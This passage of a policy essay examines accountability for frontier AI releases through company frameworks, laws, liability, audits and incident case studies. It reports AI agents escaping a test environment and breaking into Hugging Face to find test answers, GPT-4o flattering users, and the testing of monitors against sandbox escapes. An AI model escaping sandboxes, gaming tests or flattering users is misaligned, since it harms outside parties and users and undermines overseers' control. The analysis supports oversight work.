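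The offering did not itself change who approves a release. Frazier had seen nothing in the prospectus that explicitly required executives to defer to the board about releasing a dangerous model. Under the scaling policy, executives need the board's approval only when the argument for going ahead depends heavily on the risks other companies' models already pose. The trustees' main power over an ordinary release is therefore indirect. They can choose directors who would challenge the chief executive, or demand an outside review, but the model may already be public by then.

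### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind and Meta have been less specific about who answers for a release. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, revised in September 2025, requires a safety case for a model that reaches a dangerous level of capability, and a corporate governance body must find that case adequate before general release. The revision extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. This is useful because a model can do damage inside a company before it is released.

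Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 leaves the decision to a leadership team, which can approve a model, ask for more tests or require stronger protections. Meta committed not to release a model it rated high-risk, and to stop developing one it rated critical, until it had reduced the danger. Neither company's framework gives an outside body a role like that of Anthropic's trust. When a council or an unnamed leadership team decides, it is also harder to tell afterwards which person should have refused.

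### Rules that depend on what rivals do

OpenAI can lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable protections. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and conclude that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are stronger. OpenAI added this clause in a revision that *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented as a set of stronger requirements. Fortune (2025) reported that the revision divided safety experts, and that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk.

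The argument for such clauses is that one company's restraint may do little to reduce the total danger. Suppose a rival releases an unprotected model that can help amateurs make a biological weapon, and the yearly chance of an attack rises from 1% to 5%. If OpenAI then releases a similar model, the chance rises to 5.1% with full safeguards or 5.3% with lighter ones. Full safeguards prevent only 0.2 percentage points of risk because most people who would misuse OpenAI's model can already use the rival's. The same safeguards might have prevented ten times as much if the rival had released nothing.

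Anthropic adds that a careful company that stops developing models may lose its ability to do safety research, while the companies with the weakest protections determine how fast AI advances. This argument is plausible but also convenient for a company that wants to continue. How far it justifies a release depends on whether the company's research makes other developers' models safer.

Critics can reply that the clause weakens the duty when companies are under the most pressure to break it. A rival's launch gives a chief executive a commercial reason to hurry, and under the clause it may also justify using fewer safeguards. The executive must also judge the rival's protections from outside, and a harsh judgement would be profitable. If five companies each reason this way and each add 0.2 percentage points of risk, together they add one percentage point, doubling the risk that existed before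 the first careless release.

OpenAI's promise to stay safer than the rival is a weak limit on its own. If OpenAI's safeguards blocked 95% of attempts at misuse and the rival's blocked 40%, OpenAI could drop to 45% and still keep that promise. The main limit has to come from the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI judges whether it has met that condition. The clause also doesn't require OpenAI to restore its old safeguards if the rival later improves.

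Rivals can also affect an ordinary assessment, because the Safety Advisory Group considers the risk from other companies' models when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. This part of the framework does not separately require the company to announce that a competitor's behaviour made the difference. Google DeepMind and Meta have had similar provisions. In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Meta's critical rating applied to models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so the rating could be less likely to apply if a rival already had an equally dangerous model.

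Thompson's objection to "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" applies to companies as well as employees. A rival's release may change which safeguards are worthwhile, but OpenAI remains responsible for its own model.

Anthropic commits to delay in two competitive situations. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a model able to automate AI research, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses the lead. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither commitment covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, which may be the most dangerous situation. Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing even where it has made no commitment.

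The policy addresses the conflict of interest sensibly. If a comparison with rivals plays a major part in the decision to proceed, the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report. Executives therefore need approval from people outside management when they use the excuse that tempts them most. However, the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, so the officer may end up deciding whether the comparison played a "major" part. Letting the trust decide that would close the gap.

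Developers would have less need for these clauses if they all followed the same rules. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for developers to act together, alongside government measures, to keep safety in step with capabilities. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a later proposal that would require developers to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each of a series of agreed limits. OpenAI has left open where the first limit should be and how a company would pass the check.

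### Who can change the rules

A rule restrains an executive less if the executive can rewrite it. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designate normally decides, and the board can reverse the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, which take effect only if the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic's arrangement is safer in this respect because executives who want an exception cannot approve it themselves.

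Barkett and colleagues suggested comparing versions of these policies to see whether companies loosen their rules in response to evidence or to competition. Anthropic's reasons for rewriting its policy in February 2026 were mixed. It had new evidence about the rules, having found that tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but a long laboratory trial was inconclusive. Anthropic also cited a political climate hostile to regulation and safeguards that it might be unable to build alone. These made the old commitment harder to keep but did not show that the danger had fallen.

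On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that it was becoming hard to rule this out with confidence. Anthropic published both its doubts and its reasons for the change, so outsiders can judge them. They would have had much less to examine if the company had quietly reinterpreted the old threshold.

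### Whether companies keep their promises

In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one set of tests three days late, replaced some specified tests without first changing the policy, left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and failed to design tests in one area to provide the required safety margin. It judged that none of these failures posed more than minimal risk.

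Some of these failures led Anthropic to relax its rules. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six, and dropped the requirement for a precise margin because it did not think anyone could calculate one reliably. A longer interval may allow better tests, and a precise figure that nobody can justify offers little protection. But when a company breaks a rule, assesses the harm itself and then relaxes the rule, outsiders need evidence beyond the company's own account.

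In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for public evidence that 16 companies had kept their promises to the US government. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The average was 53% overall and 17% for protecting model weights. Only public evidence counted, so a company could lose points by keeping good work secret. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, graded companies' safety practices more broadly, giving Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a D.

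Neither exercise could show how a release decision was made inside a company. A reviewer with access to internal records could check whether the right people received a report, when they approved it and whether they answered objections. Anthropic has committed to an outside review of this kind about once a year, but the review covers whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether its decisions were good.

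In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate the company's safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models. The assessment protocols cover secure on-site work, discussions with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. These assessors should learn far more than Apollo could in its three days with Astra. If they also recorded what changes they asked OpenAI to make before a launch and how its leadership responded, outsiders could begin to see how the company uses the authority its framework describes.

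## What laws and public agreements require of developers and regulators

Laws are harder to change than a company's own framework, and they can give officials powers that a company would not offer voluntarily.

The European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set duties for frontier developers. The US federal government relies mainly on voluntary arrangements, including an executive order of June 2026 and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed that September. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI.) The table also includes Britain's Automated Vehicles Act as an example of a legislature moving responsibility from a person to a company.

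| | Status in December 2026 | Who holds the duty | What officials can do before release | What they can do afterwards | If they do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | In force, and enforceable since August 2026 | The provider | Receive notice of the most powerful models | Test, restrict or recall a model, and fine the provider | The release goes ahead and the duties remain |
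| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | The frontier developer | Receive reports | Seek penalties | The same |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | The frontier developer | Receive reports | Seek penalties and write further rules | The same |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Passed in 2024, with the main rules planned for 2027 | The authorised company | Refuse authorisation | Fine the company, or suspend or withdraw authorisation | The car cannot legally drive itself |
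| June executive order | In effect, but its framework is unpublished | Federal agencies; companies take part by choice | Examine a model for up to 30 days if the company offers it | Nothing new | The release goes ahead |
| White House Accord | Signed, with first deadlines on 31 December | Six companies, by promise | Nothing new | Nothing new | The release goes ahead |

### Providers and deployers in Europe

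The AI Act distinguishes a provider, which develops a model or system and puts it on the market under its own name, from a deployer, which uses a system in its work. Suppose a software company builds a tool on a frontier model to decide which emergency patients a hospital should treat first. The frontier developer is the model's provider, the software company is the tool's provider, and the hospital is the deployer. The hospital must follow the tool's instructions, have competent staff oversee it, and report serious incidents. If it substantially modifies the tool, it takes on a provider's duties. The rules for high-risk uses like this one were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

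This division gives each party duties that match what it controls, which partly answers the objection that a developer can't control what its customers do. But the hospital could still assume that the software company tested the model, while the software company assumes that the developer did. BAE Systems, QinetiQ and the ministry made this mistake with the Nimrod.

The EU AI Act places its strictest duties for AI models on providers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training used more than 10^25 calculations. The provider must test such a model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission does not approve models before release, but afterwards it can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require the provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide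 annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act, is more specific about who inside the company must act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assign four kinds of responsibility. A board committee or similar body oversees systemic risk. The executives who run risky work, such as the head of research, are responsible for the risks it creates. Another executive, who may not also run research or product development, supports and monitors those executives. Someone such as the head of internal audit checks that the arrangement works.

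Keeping the monitoring executive out of product development removes one conflict of interest. But the company still judges whether a model's risks are acceptable, and the code does not expressly give the monitoring executive the power to stop a release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to Meta.

### Enforceable promises in California and New York

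*California's SB 53*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, describes SB 53 as the first state law aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI. New York later borrowed much of its language for the RAISE Act, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley. Both laws cover developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations and place extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

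These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must publish a report on each new model before deploying it, and large developers must also send officials summaries of the risks from models that only their staff use.

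Neither law requires an official to approve a release. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law relies on publication and reporting instead. The statement of purpose in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* still links public safety to developers "taking due care", but the state probably couldn't penalise a company for carelessness under that phrase alone.

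According to a California Legislature analysis of SB 53, a developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If a company's framework requires six weeks of tests and the company releases a model after four, the state attorney general could take it to court. But if the company had first rewritten its framework to require four weeks, it would have complied. In California it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days, which at least lets outsiders see when a company has weakened its framework.

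The penalties are also small. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million in less than half an hour. The laws will therefore probably influence large developers more through bad publicity and fear of lawsuits than through fines.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. In New York, they must also warn the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But most of New York's definition covers only incidents that have already harmed someone. A similar New York rule would probably have required OpenAI to report its models' escape from their sandbox in July 2026 only if the models had deceived the company in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This is a serious gap because near misses are often the best warning of an accident. A new office in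 New York's Department of Financial Services can write further reporting rules, which could narrow the gap.

The developers' duties continue even if officials ignore the reports. But the RAISE Act gives victims no right to sue under it, so if the attorney general does not act, nobody else can enforce those duties directly. Congress could also override the state laws. In June, the law firm Pillsbury noted that a bipartisan draft bill would temporarily block certain state AI laws. In October, Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* still listed 1 January 2027 as the date New York's transparency rules would take effect.

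### Britain's self-driving cars

Under ordinary traffic law, the person at the wheel is responsible for how a car drives. For vehicles that the government has authorised to drive themselves, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead makes an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or the software developer, responsible. The person in the driving seat can't be prosecuted if, for example, the car runs a red light while driving itself.

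That person still has some duties, such as insuring the car and taking over when the system asks and gives them enough time. This sensibly addresses Elish's worry about operators who take the blame for machines they barely control, because the driver is responsible for responding to a clear warning and the company for whether the car drove safely.

The car may not legally drive itself without authorisation, so the company cannot treat the regulator's silence as approval. The company remains responsible after authorisation, and the regulator can fine it, order it to fix a fault or withdraw its permission. The Act also makes it a crime to withhold safety information from the regulator or provide false information about safety. Separate inspectors will investigate serious incidents without assigning blame. Under an earlier law, the car's insurer pays victims first, so they do not have to prove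 which line of code caused the crash. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works. The system would also be hard to copy for general-purpose AI. Parliament was able to require self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, but there is no similar standard for a model that writes poems, runs laboratories and finds security flaws.

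### The June order and the power to stop a model

In Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, President Trump asked frontier developers to let the government examine their most capable models. According to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the order is a weaker version of a draft that Trump rejected in May.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, directs agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the test to decide which models are "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licensing or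 approval of new models.

The order gives the government no new power to stop a release, even if its review finds a serious danger. The developer can proceed if the review finishes late or finds nothing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part or if the review is too short to find the risks.

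In August the companies agreed to a framework for these reviews, but the administration chose not to publish it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the framework covered closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that posed national security risks, although a person familiar with the meeting said neither condition was clearly defined. Models with published weights appear to fall outside the framework, even though developers can never recall them once released. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish it.

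In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, AI policy consultant Michelle De Mooy (2026) accepts that the government has good reason to review such models. She wants officials to publish the abilities that trigger a review, limit how long it can last, explain their decisions in writing and allow appeals. If the time limit passes, she would let the release go ahead unless the government can name a legal power to stop it.

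That rule protects companies from endless delay, but a dangerous model could reach the public because the reviewers were busy. The rule is safe only if the developer still has to satisfy itself that the model is ready. De Mooy points out that companies could advertise that their models had completed the government's review. Customers and some of the company's own engineers might take this to mean that the government had found the model safe.

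The government can also use export control law to stop a model. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. The shutdown lasted 19 days. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented.

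The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could help someone operate a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. Without published criteria, outsiders could not tell whether the government had prevented a disaster or punished a company it disliked. Just Security, a law and policy website, warned that unless the government considered broader safety rules, the department might be left with one-off private orders like this one.

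### The White House Accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed the Accord with Trump on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four commitments:

1. The company sets up internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack into other systems.
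2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this, hears from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

The White House announced deadlines on 3 December. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "will aim" to have the board committees review compliance by the January date too.

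Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that these promises are voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish their work. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, release a model in January and receive the first report in June without missing a deadline.

The Accord sets no penalty for a company that breaks its promises. Its four commitments also do not specify what the auditor may see. An auditor with the company's training logs could find problems that one with only the finished model would miss. The board committee must make sure that someone fixes known problems, but none of the commitments expressly lets the committee, the internal team or the auditor halt a release in the meantime.

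Even so, the Accord may improve some companies' practices. It gives the board a source of information other than the chief executive, and an employee who sees a control fail can point to a public promise. It could also make the companies look safer than they are, since the internal team, the auditor and the committee may all rely on the same company data.

### Self-policing or a power to block

The administration wants companies to take responsibility without new rules. Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, and called the Accord "morally binding". Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Sacks, by then advising Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. In October the leaders of the administration's AI task force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".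 But Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that they did not discuss new laws or rules at their first official meeting.

There are good arguments for this approach. Developers understand their models better than officials do, and can change a control in days, while a legislature may take years. Delay can also lead to deaths or financial losses. The June order asks agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities use advanced AI to defend themselves, and a slow review could leave these organizations exposed to attackers who already have a comparable model.

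A company can accept responsibility and still need permission to proceed, as nuclear operators do. The administration's argument supports holding the developer responsible first, but it doesn't justify denying everyone else the power to block a deployment.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the Accord but called it only "a start". He had proposed in June that the government be able to block a model if outside assessment found unacceptable risks, with protections against political favouritism. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called for legislation requiring frontier developers to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and host evaluators inside the company. Under this proposal, the government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes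 a general pause.

Much of this plan applies before release, which matters because a model can do harm while only the company's staff are using it. It would also restrict Amodei's own company. The difficulty is deciding when training is too risky, since officials would have to predict what a model will do before it is finished.

Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules for their own benefit. This danger is real because compliance can burden smaller companies more. If it costs $50 million a year, that is 0.25% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue, but 10% for one with $500 million. A regulator could reduce this burden by exempting small companies, as the state laws partly do, and by paying for some of the tests itself. But a smaller company should not escape scrutiny if its model is as dangerous as those of larger companies.

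The charge also applies to the administration's own approach. Under the Accord, the largest companies will develop the standards by which others judge them, and smaller developers complain that a few dominant companies shaped the unpublished review framework. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to a political committee aligned with Trump in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The donation is a reason to want published criteria and officials whom the companies cannot influence, though it does not show that OpenAI received special treatment.

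Critics of self-policing think companies will break voluntary promises when keeping them becomes expensive. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, which at first had no outside checks, offers some evidence for this view. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, has co-sponsored a bill to put oversight under civilian leadership, arguing that a civilian agency is easier to question than the national security services. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wants the government to disclose any restriction on a model and courts to be able to review the restriction. These safeguards would have been useful in the dispute over Fable and Mythos, whichever side was right.

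The strongest case is for giving regulators a narrow power to block deployment, with public criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal. The power would not need to cover every new model, but regulators would need enough expert staff to use it. Officials who cannot judge a model will tend to approve it on the developer's word or delay it out of caution.

### Liability when the regulator does nothing

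A victim can sue a developer even if no official reviewed the model. In an ordinary negligence case, the victim must show that the company owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused their loss. The last two are especially hard to prove with AI because the company usually holds the evidence. If a model deletes a hospital's records, for example, the hospital may not know whether the developer had seen similar deletions in its tests.

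*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that this secrecy makes it hard to verify developers' safety claims and to establish who is liable after an accident. Drawing on nuclear energy, aviation software, cybersecurity and healthcare, the paper proposes that frontier developers keep much fuller safety documentation. These records would help a court reconstruct what the company knew, which tests it ran and who accepted the remaining risk. A careful company could also use them in its defense, to show that it had taken a warning seriously.

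A company that fears lawsuits may discourage engineers from documenting their doubts, since each note could become evidence against it. Courts or legislators can counter this by treating missing records as a reason to believe the victim. The European Union's new product liability directive similarly lets courts presume that a product was defective if the company does not disclose relevant evidence.

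EU member states must put the revised Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product, so people who suffer injury or certain other losses do not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. They must still show that the product was defective and caused the harm, unless a court presumes the defect or the causal link. Businesses cannot claim for their own losses.

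As Shavell's model shows, liability can cover dangers that a regulator has not foreseen, but it offers weak protection against disasters too large for the company to pay for.

Developers want to be safe from lawsuits if they follow the rules. SB 813, a bill introduced in California in 2025, proposed giving developers a defence against some claims if a state-approved private body had certified their models. This protection could persuade companies to accept audits they would otherwise avoid, and would make their costs more predictable.

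American courts, however, usually treat compliance with a safety law as evidence of reasonable care, not as proof of it. They take a similar view of industry custom. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost the barges they were towing in a storm. The tugs lacked working radios, which would have warned them to turn back. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but the court still held the owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution. By this reasoning, a developer could meet the minimum standards that the Accord's signatories write for themselves and still be negligent.

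Treating compliance as a complete defence would be dangerous where rules require as little as those of California and New York. Larkfield, the invented company whose model deleted files in 8 of 400 test runs, could have published a framework, followed it, filed every report on time and released the model anyway. Under such a defence, the patients who missed urgent treatment could recover no damages, and the next company with a similar warning would have less reason to delay release.

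A limited defence is easier to justify. Suppose a regulator studied a specific danger, received all the company's evidence and set a precaution, which the company then took. It seems unfair to make the company pay because a jury later prefers a different precaution. The defence should not cover dangers the regulator never examined or dangers about which the company withheld facts. A company that wanted the defence would then have a reason to tell the regulator about its worst test results.

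### What a frontier AI audit involves

Courts and regulators would both benefit if someone had examined the company before anything went wrong. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would need deep and secure access to non-public information. Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing more information cannot replace auditing, because some details are legitimately confidential and others take expertise to interpret.

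An audit goes further than a test of the model. Suppose a company claims that its monitoring catches 95% of attempts to escape a sandbox. An evaluator with access only to the model could measure how often it tries to escape, but not how often the monitoring catches it. An auditor could stage 200 escapes without warning the monitoring staff and count the alarms. If only 150 alarms went off, the true figure would be closer to 75%. The auditor could also find out whether anyone responded.

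Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, ranging from audits of particular systems over a limited time to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive its auditors. These levels would let a customer tell a brief inspection from a thorough one, which the Accord's reference to an "external auditor" does not. But a company that claims very little can still pass an audit against its own claims, so the audit also needs a standard set by someone else.

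An auditor that depends on the company it audits for its next contract has a reason to be lenient, as the Gujarat auditors were. Insurers could pay the auditors instead, since insurers lose money if they underestimate a risk. But an insurer whose policy covers at most $1 billion has no financial reason to care whether a disaster costs $2 billion or $50 billion. A government could pay from a levy on developers and choose the auditors itself, although a government that wants its country to win the AI race may not want strict auditors.

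The rules for financial auditing offer a partial solution. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the US Congress required every listed company to have a committee of independent directors that hires, pays and oversees its financial auditor. The company must also disclose when it changes auditors. The Accord's signatories could give the same job to the board committees they have promised, and let the auditor report an unresolved danger to a regulator. The company would still pay the auditor, but the executive who wanted the launch could no longer choose the auditor or quietly replace it.

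## What happened in particular AI releases and incidents

Rules and audits are useful only if they change what people do when a launch is close and someone has doubts. In each case below, someone had reason for concern before the harm or the release.

### Uber's test car in Tempe

In late 2017, while testing self-driving cars on public roads in Arizona, Uber cut the number of staff in each car from two to one. The second person had mainly recorded how the software behaved, but might also have noticed a driver who stopped watching the road. Arizona had courted the company and did not require it to show beforehand that its tests were safe.

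On 13 March 2018 Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving test programme, emailed company executives to warn that the cars were having too many accidents and that some operators lacked proper training. According to The Information, a technology news site that later obtained the email, Miller wrote that a car had been damaged nearly every other day in February. Five days after the email, one of the cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe.

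The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal body that investigates transport accidents, found in November 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. But the software repeatedly reclassified her, and Uber had not designed it to expect pedestrians outside a crosswalk. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo built into the car, so that it and Uber's system would not interfere with each other. That left only the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, to prevent a crash. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact.

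The board named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to deal with their complacency as contributing causes, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. Cameras in the cars filmed the operators, for example, but managers rarely checked the recordings. The board also criticised Arizona's transport department for insufficient oversight, and noted that Herzberg was impaired and crossing outside a crosswalk.

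Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. In March 2019 a county prosecutor, Sheila Polk, announced that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, eight months before the safety board published its findings about the company. She did not explain her reasoning in detail. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Uber had settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash.

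The case against Vasquez was probably much easier to prove than one against Uber. She was legally the driver, and a camera had filmed her looking down. Uber's failings were spread across many decisions by different people, and Arizona had few testing rules that they could have broken. Vasquez did fail at a task she could have done, so she was not simply a moral crumple zone. But Uber's managers had given one person the tedious job of watching a machine that usually worked, and had hardly checked whether she was doing it.

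### A jury divides the fault

A Miami jury held Tesla partly responsible for a similar crash. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and reached for it, and the car ran through a junction at about 60 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

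Tesla had chosen to let drivers use Autopilot on roads it had not designed the system for. In 2017, after an earlier fatal crash, the safety board recommended that carmakers prevent this, but it could not force Tesla to comply. The remaining check was the driver, whom Tesla told to stay attentive. McGee, the driver in this crash, had his foot on the accelerator, and Tesla argued that this made the crash entirely his fault.

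On 1 August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% at fault and Tesla 33%. It put the victims' losses at about $129 million, so Tesla's share was

0.33 × $129 million ≈ $43 million.

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which brought Tesla's bill to about $243 million. McGee had already settled with the victims separately.

The percentages divided the compensation, while the punitive damages were a judgement about Tesla's own conduct, so the jury could blame the driver for most of the crash and still penalise the company heavily. This is close to Goodin's view that a person's share of the compensation need not limit how far they are at fault. The risk of such a penalty also gives a developer a reason to fix a known problem, even if it expects a jury to put most of the blame on the user.

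Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. The 33% is one jury's finding about one crash and would not bind a jury dividing fault between an AI developer and a user.

### GPT-4o's flattering update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts, encouraged their anger and praised impulsive decisions. On 2 May OpenAI published a detailed account of what had gone wrong.

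The update had passed OpenAI's usual checks, with good results on automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. None of the tests the company used to approve releases measured flattery. But some expert testers who talked to the model before launch said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

OpenAI then had to choose between the testers' impressions and the figures. In its account, OpenAI wrote that "we" decided to launch because of the positive signals from users, and that this was "the wrong call". It did not say who made the decision, so outsiders cannot tell whether whoever did heard the testers' concerns directly or read a summary. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that the version had done well at bringing users back each day. If so, the company had a commercial reason to trust the figures.

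OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after finishing the release. It had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and thought this might have weakened the signal that had limited flattery. The user trial was a poor check on the training because both rewarded answers that users liked, which made this a common-cause failure. The testers were useful because they judged the model differently.

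Vague impressions are hard to act on, though. Suppose one update in ten is bad, and testers feel uneasy about 60% of bad updates and 10% of good ones. The chance that an update is bad when testers feel uneasy is

(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.4, or 40%.

That would justify a few more days of tests when delay would do little harm, but not scrapping every update that made testers uneasy.

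OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery and to let some users try updates early. It also promised to treat problems with a model's honesty, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the figures looked good. This gives testers' views more weight but doesn't give them the authority to stop a launch. The same executives could again launch a model despite testers' concerns, though they would now be breaking a public promise.

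### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. Agents running on these models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, looking for answers to the test. OpenAI had left off safeguards that it applies to public models because it wanted to see the models' full abilities. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that the company never planned to release.

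OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of the dates in the table. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) is the victim's first account.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission | One OpenAI team noticed |
| 4–8 July | The agents' activity disabled an internal server; OpenAI's security staff rebuilt it and tests resumed | The leaders of the response knew about the server, but not what the earlier sightings meant |
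| 9–13 July | Agents attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken in | The public, but nobody had identified the agent's owner |
| 19–20 July | A security alert led OpenAI to its own agents, and then to the link with Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible | The public |
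| 26 August | OpenAI published its full technical report | The public |

The best chance to prevent the attack came in early July. If the leaders of the response had understood what their colleagues saw in May, they would have had strong reason to keep the tests stopped. Instead, they treated the problem mainly as a broken server. This is an example of what Diane Vaughan calls structural secrecy.

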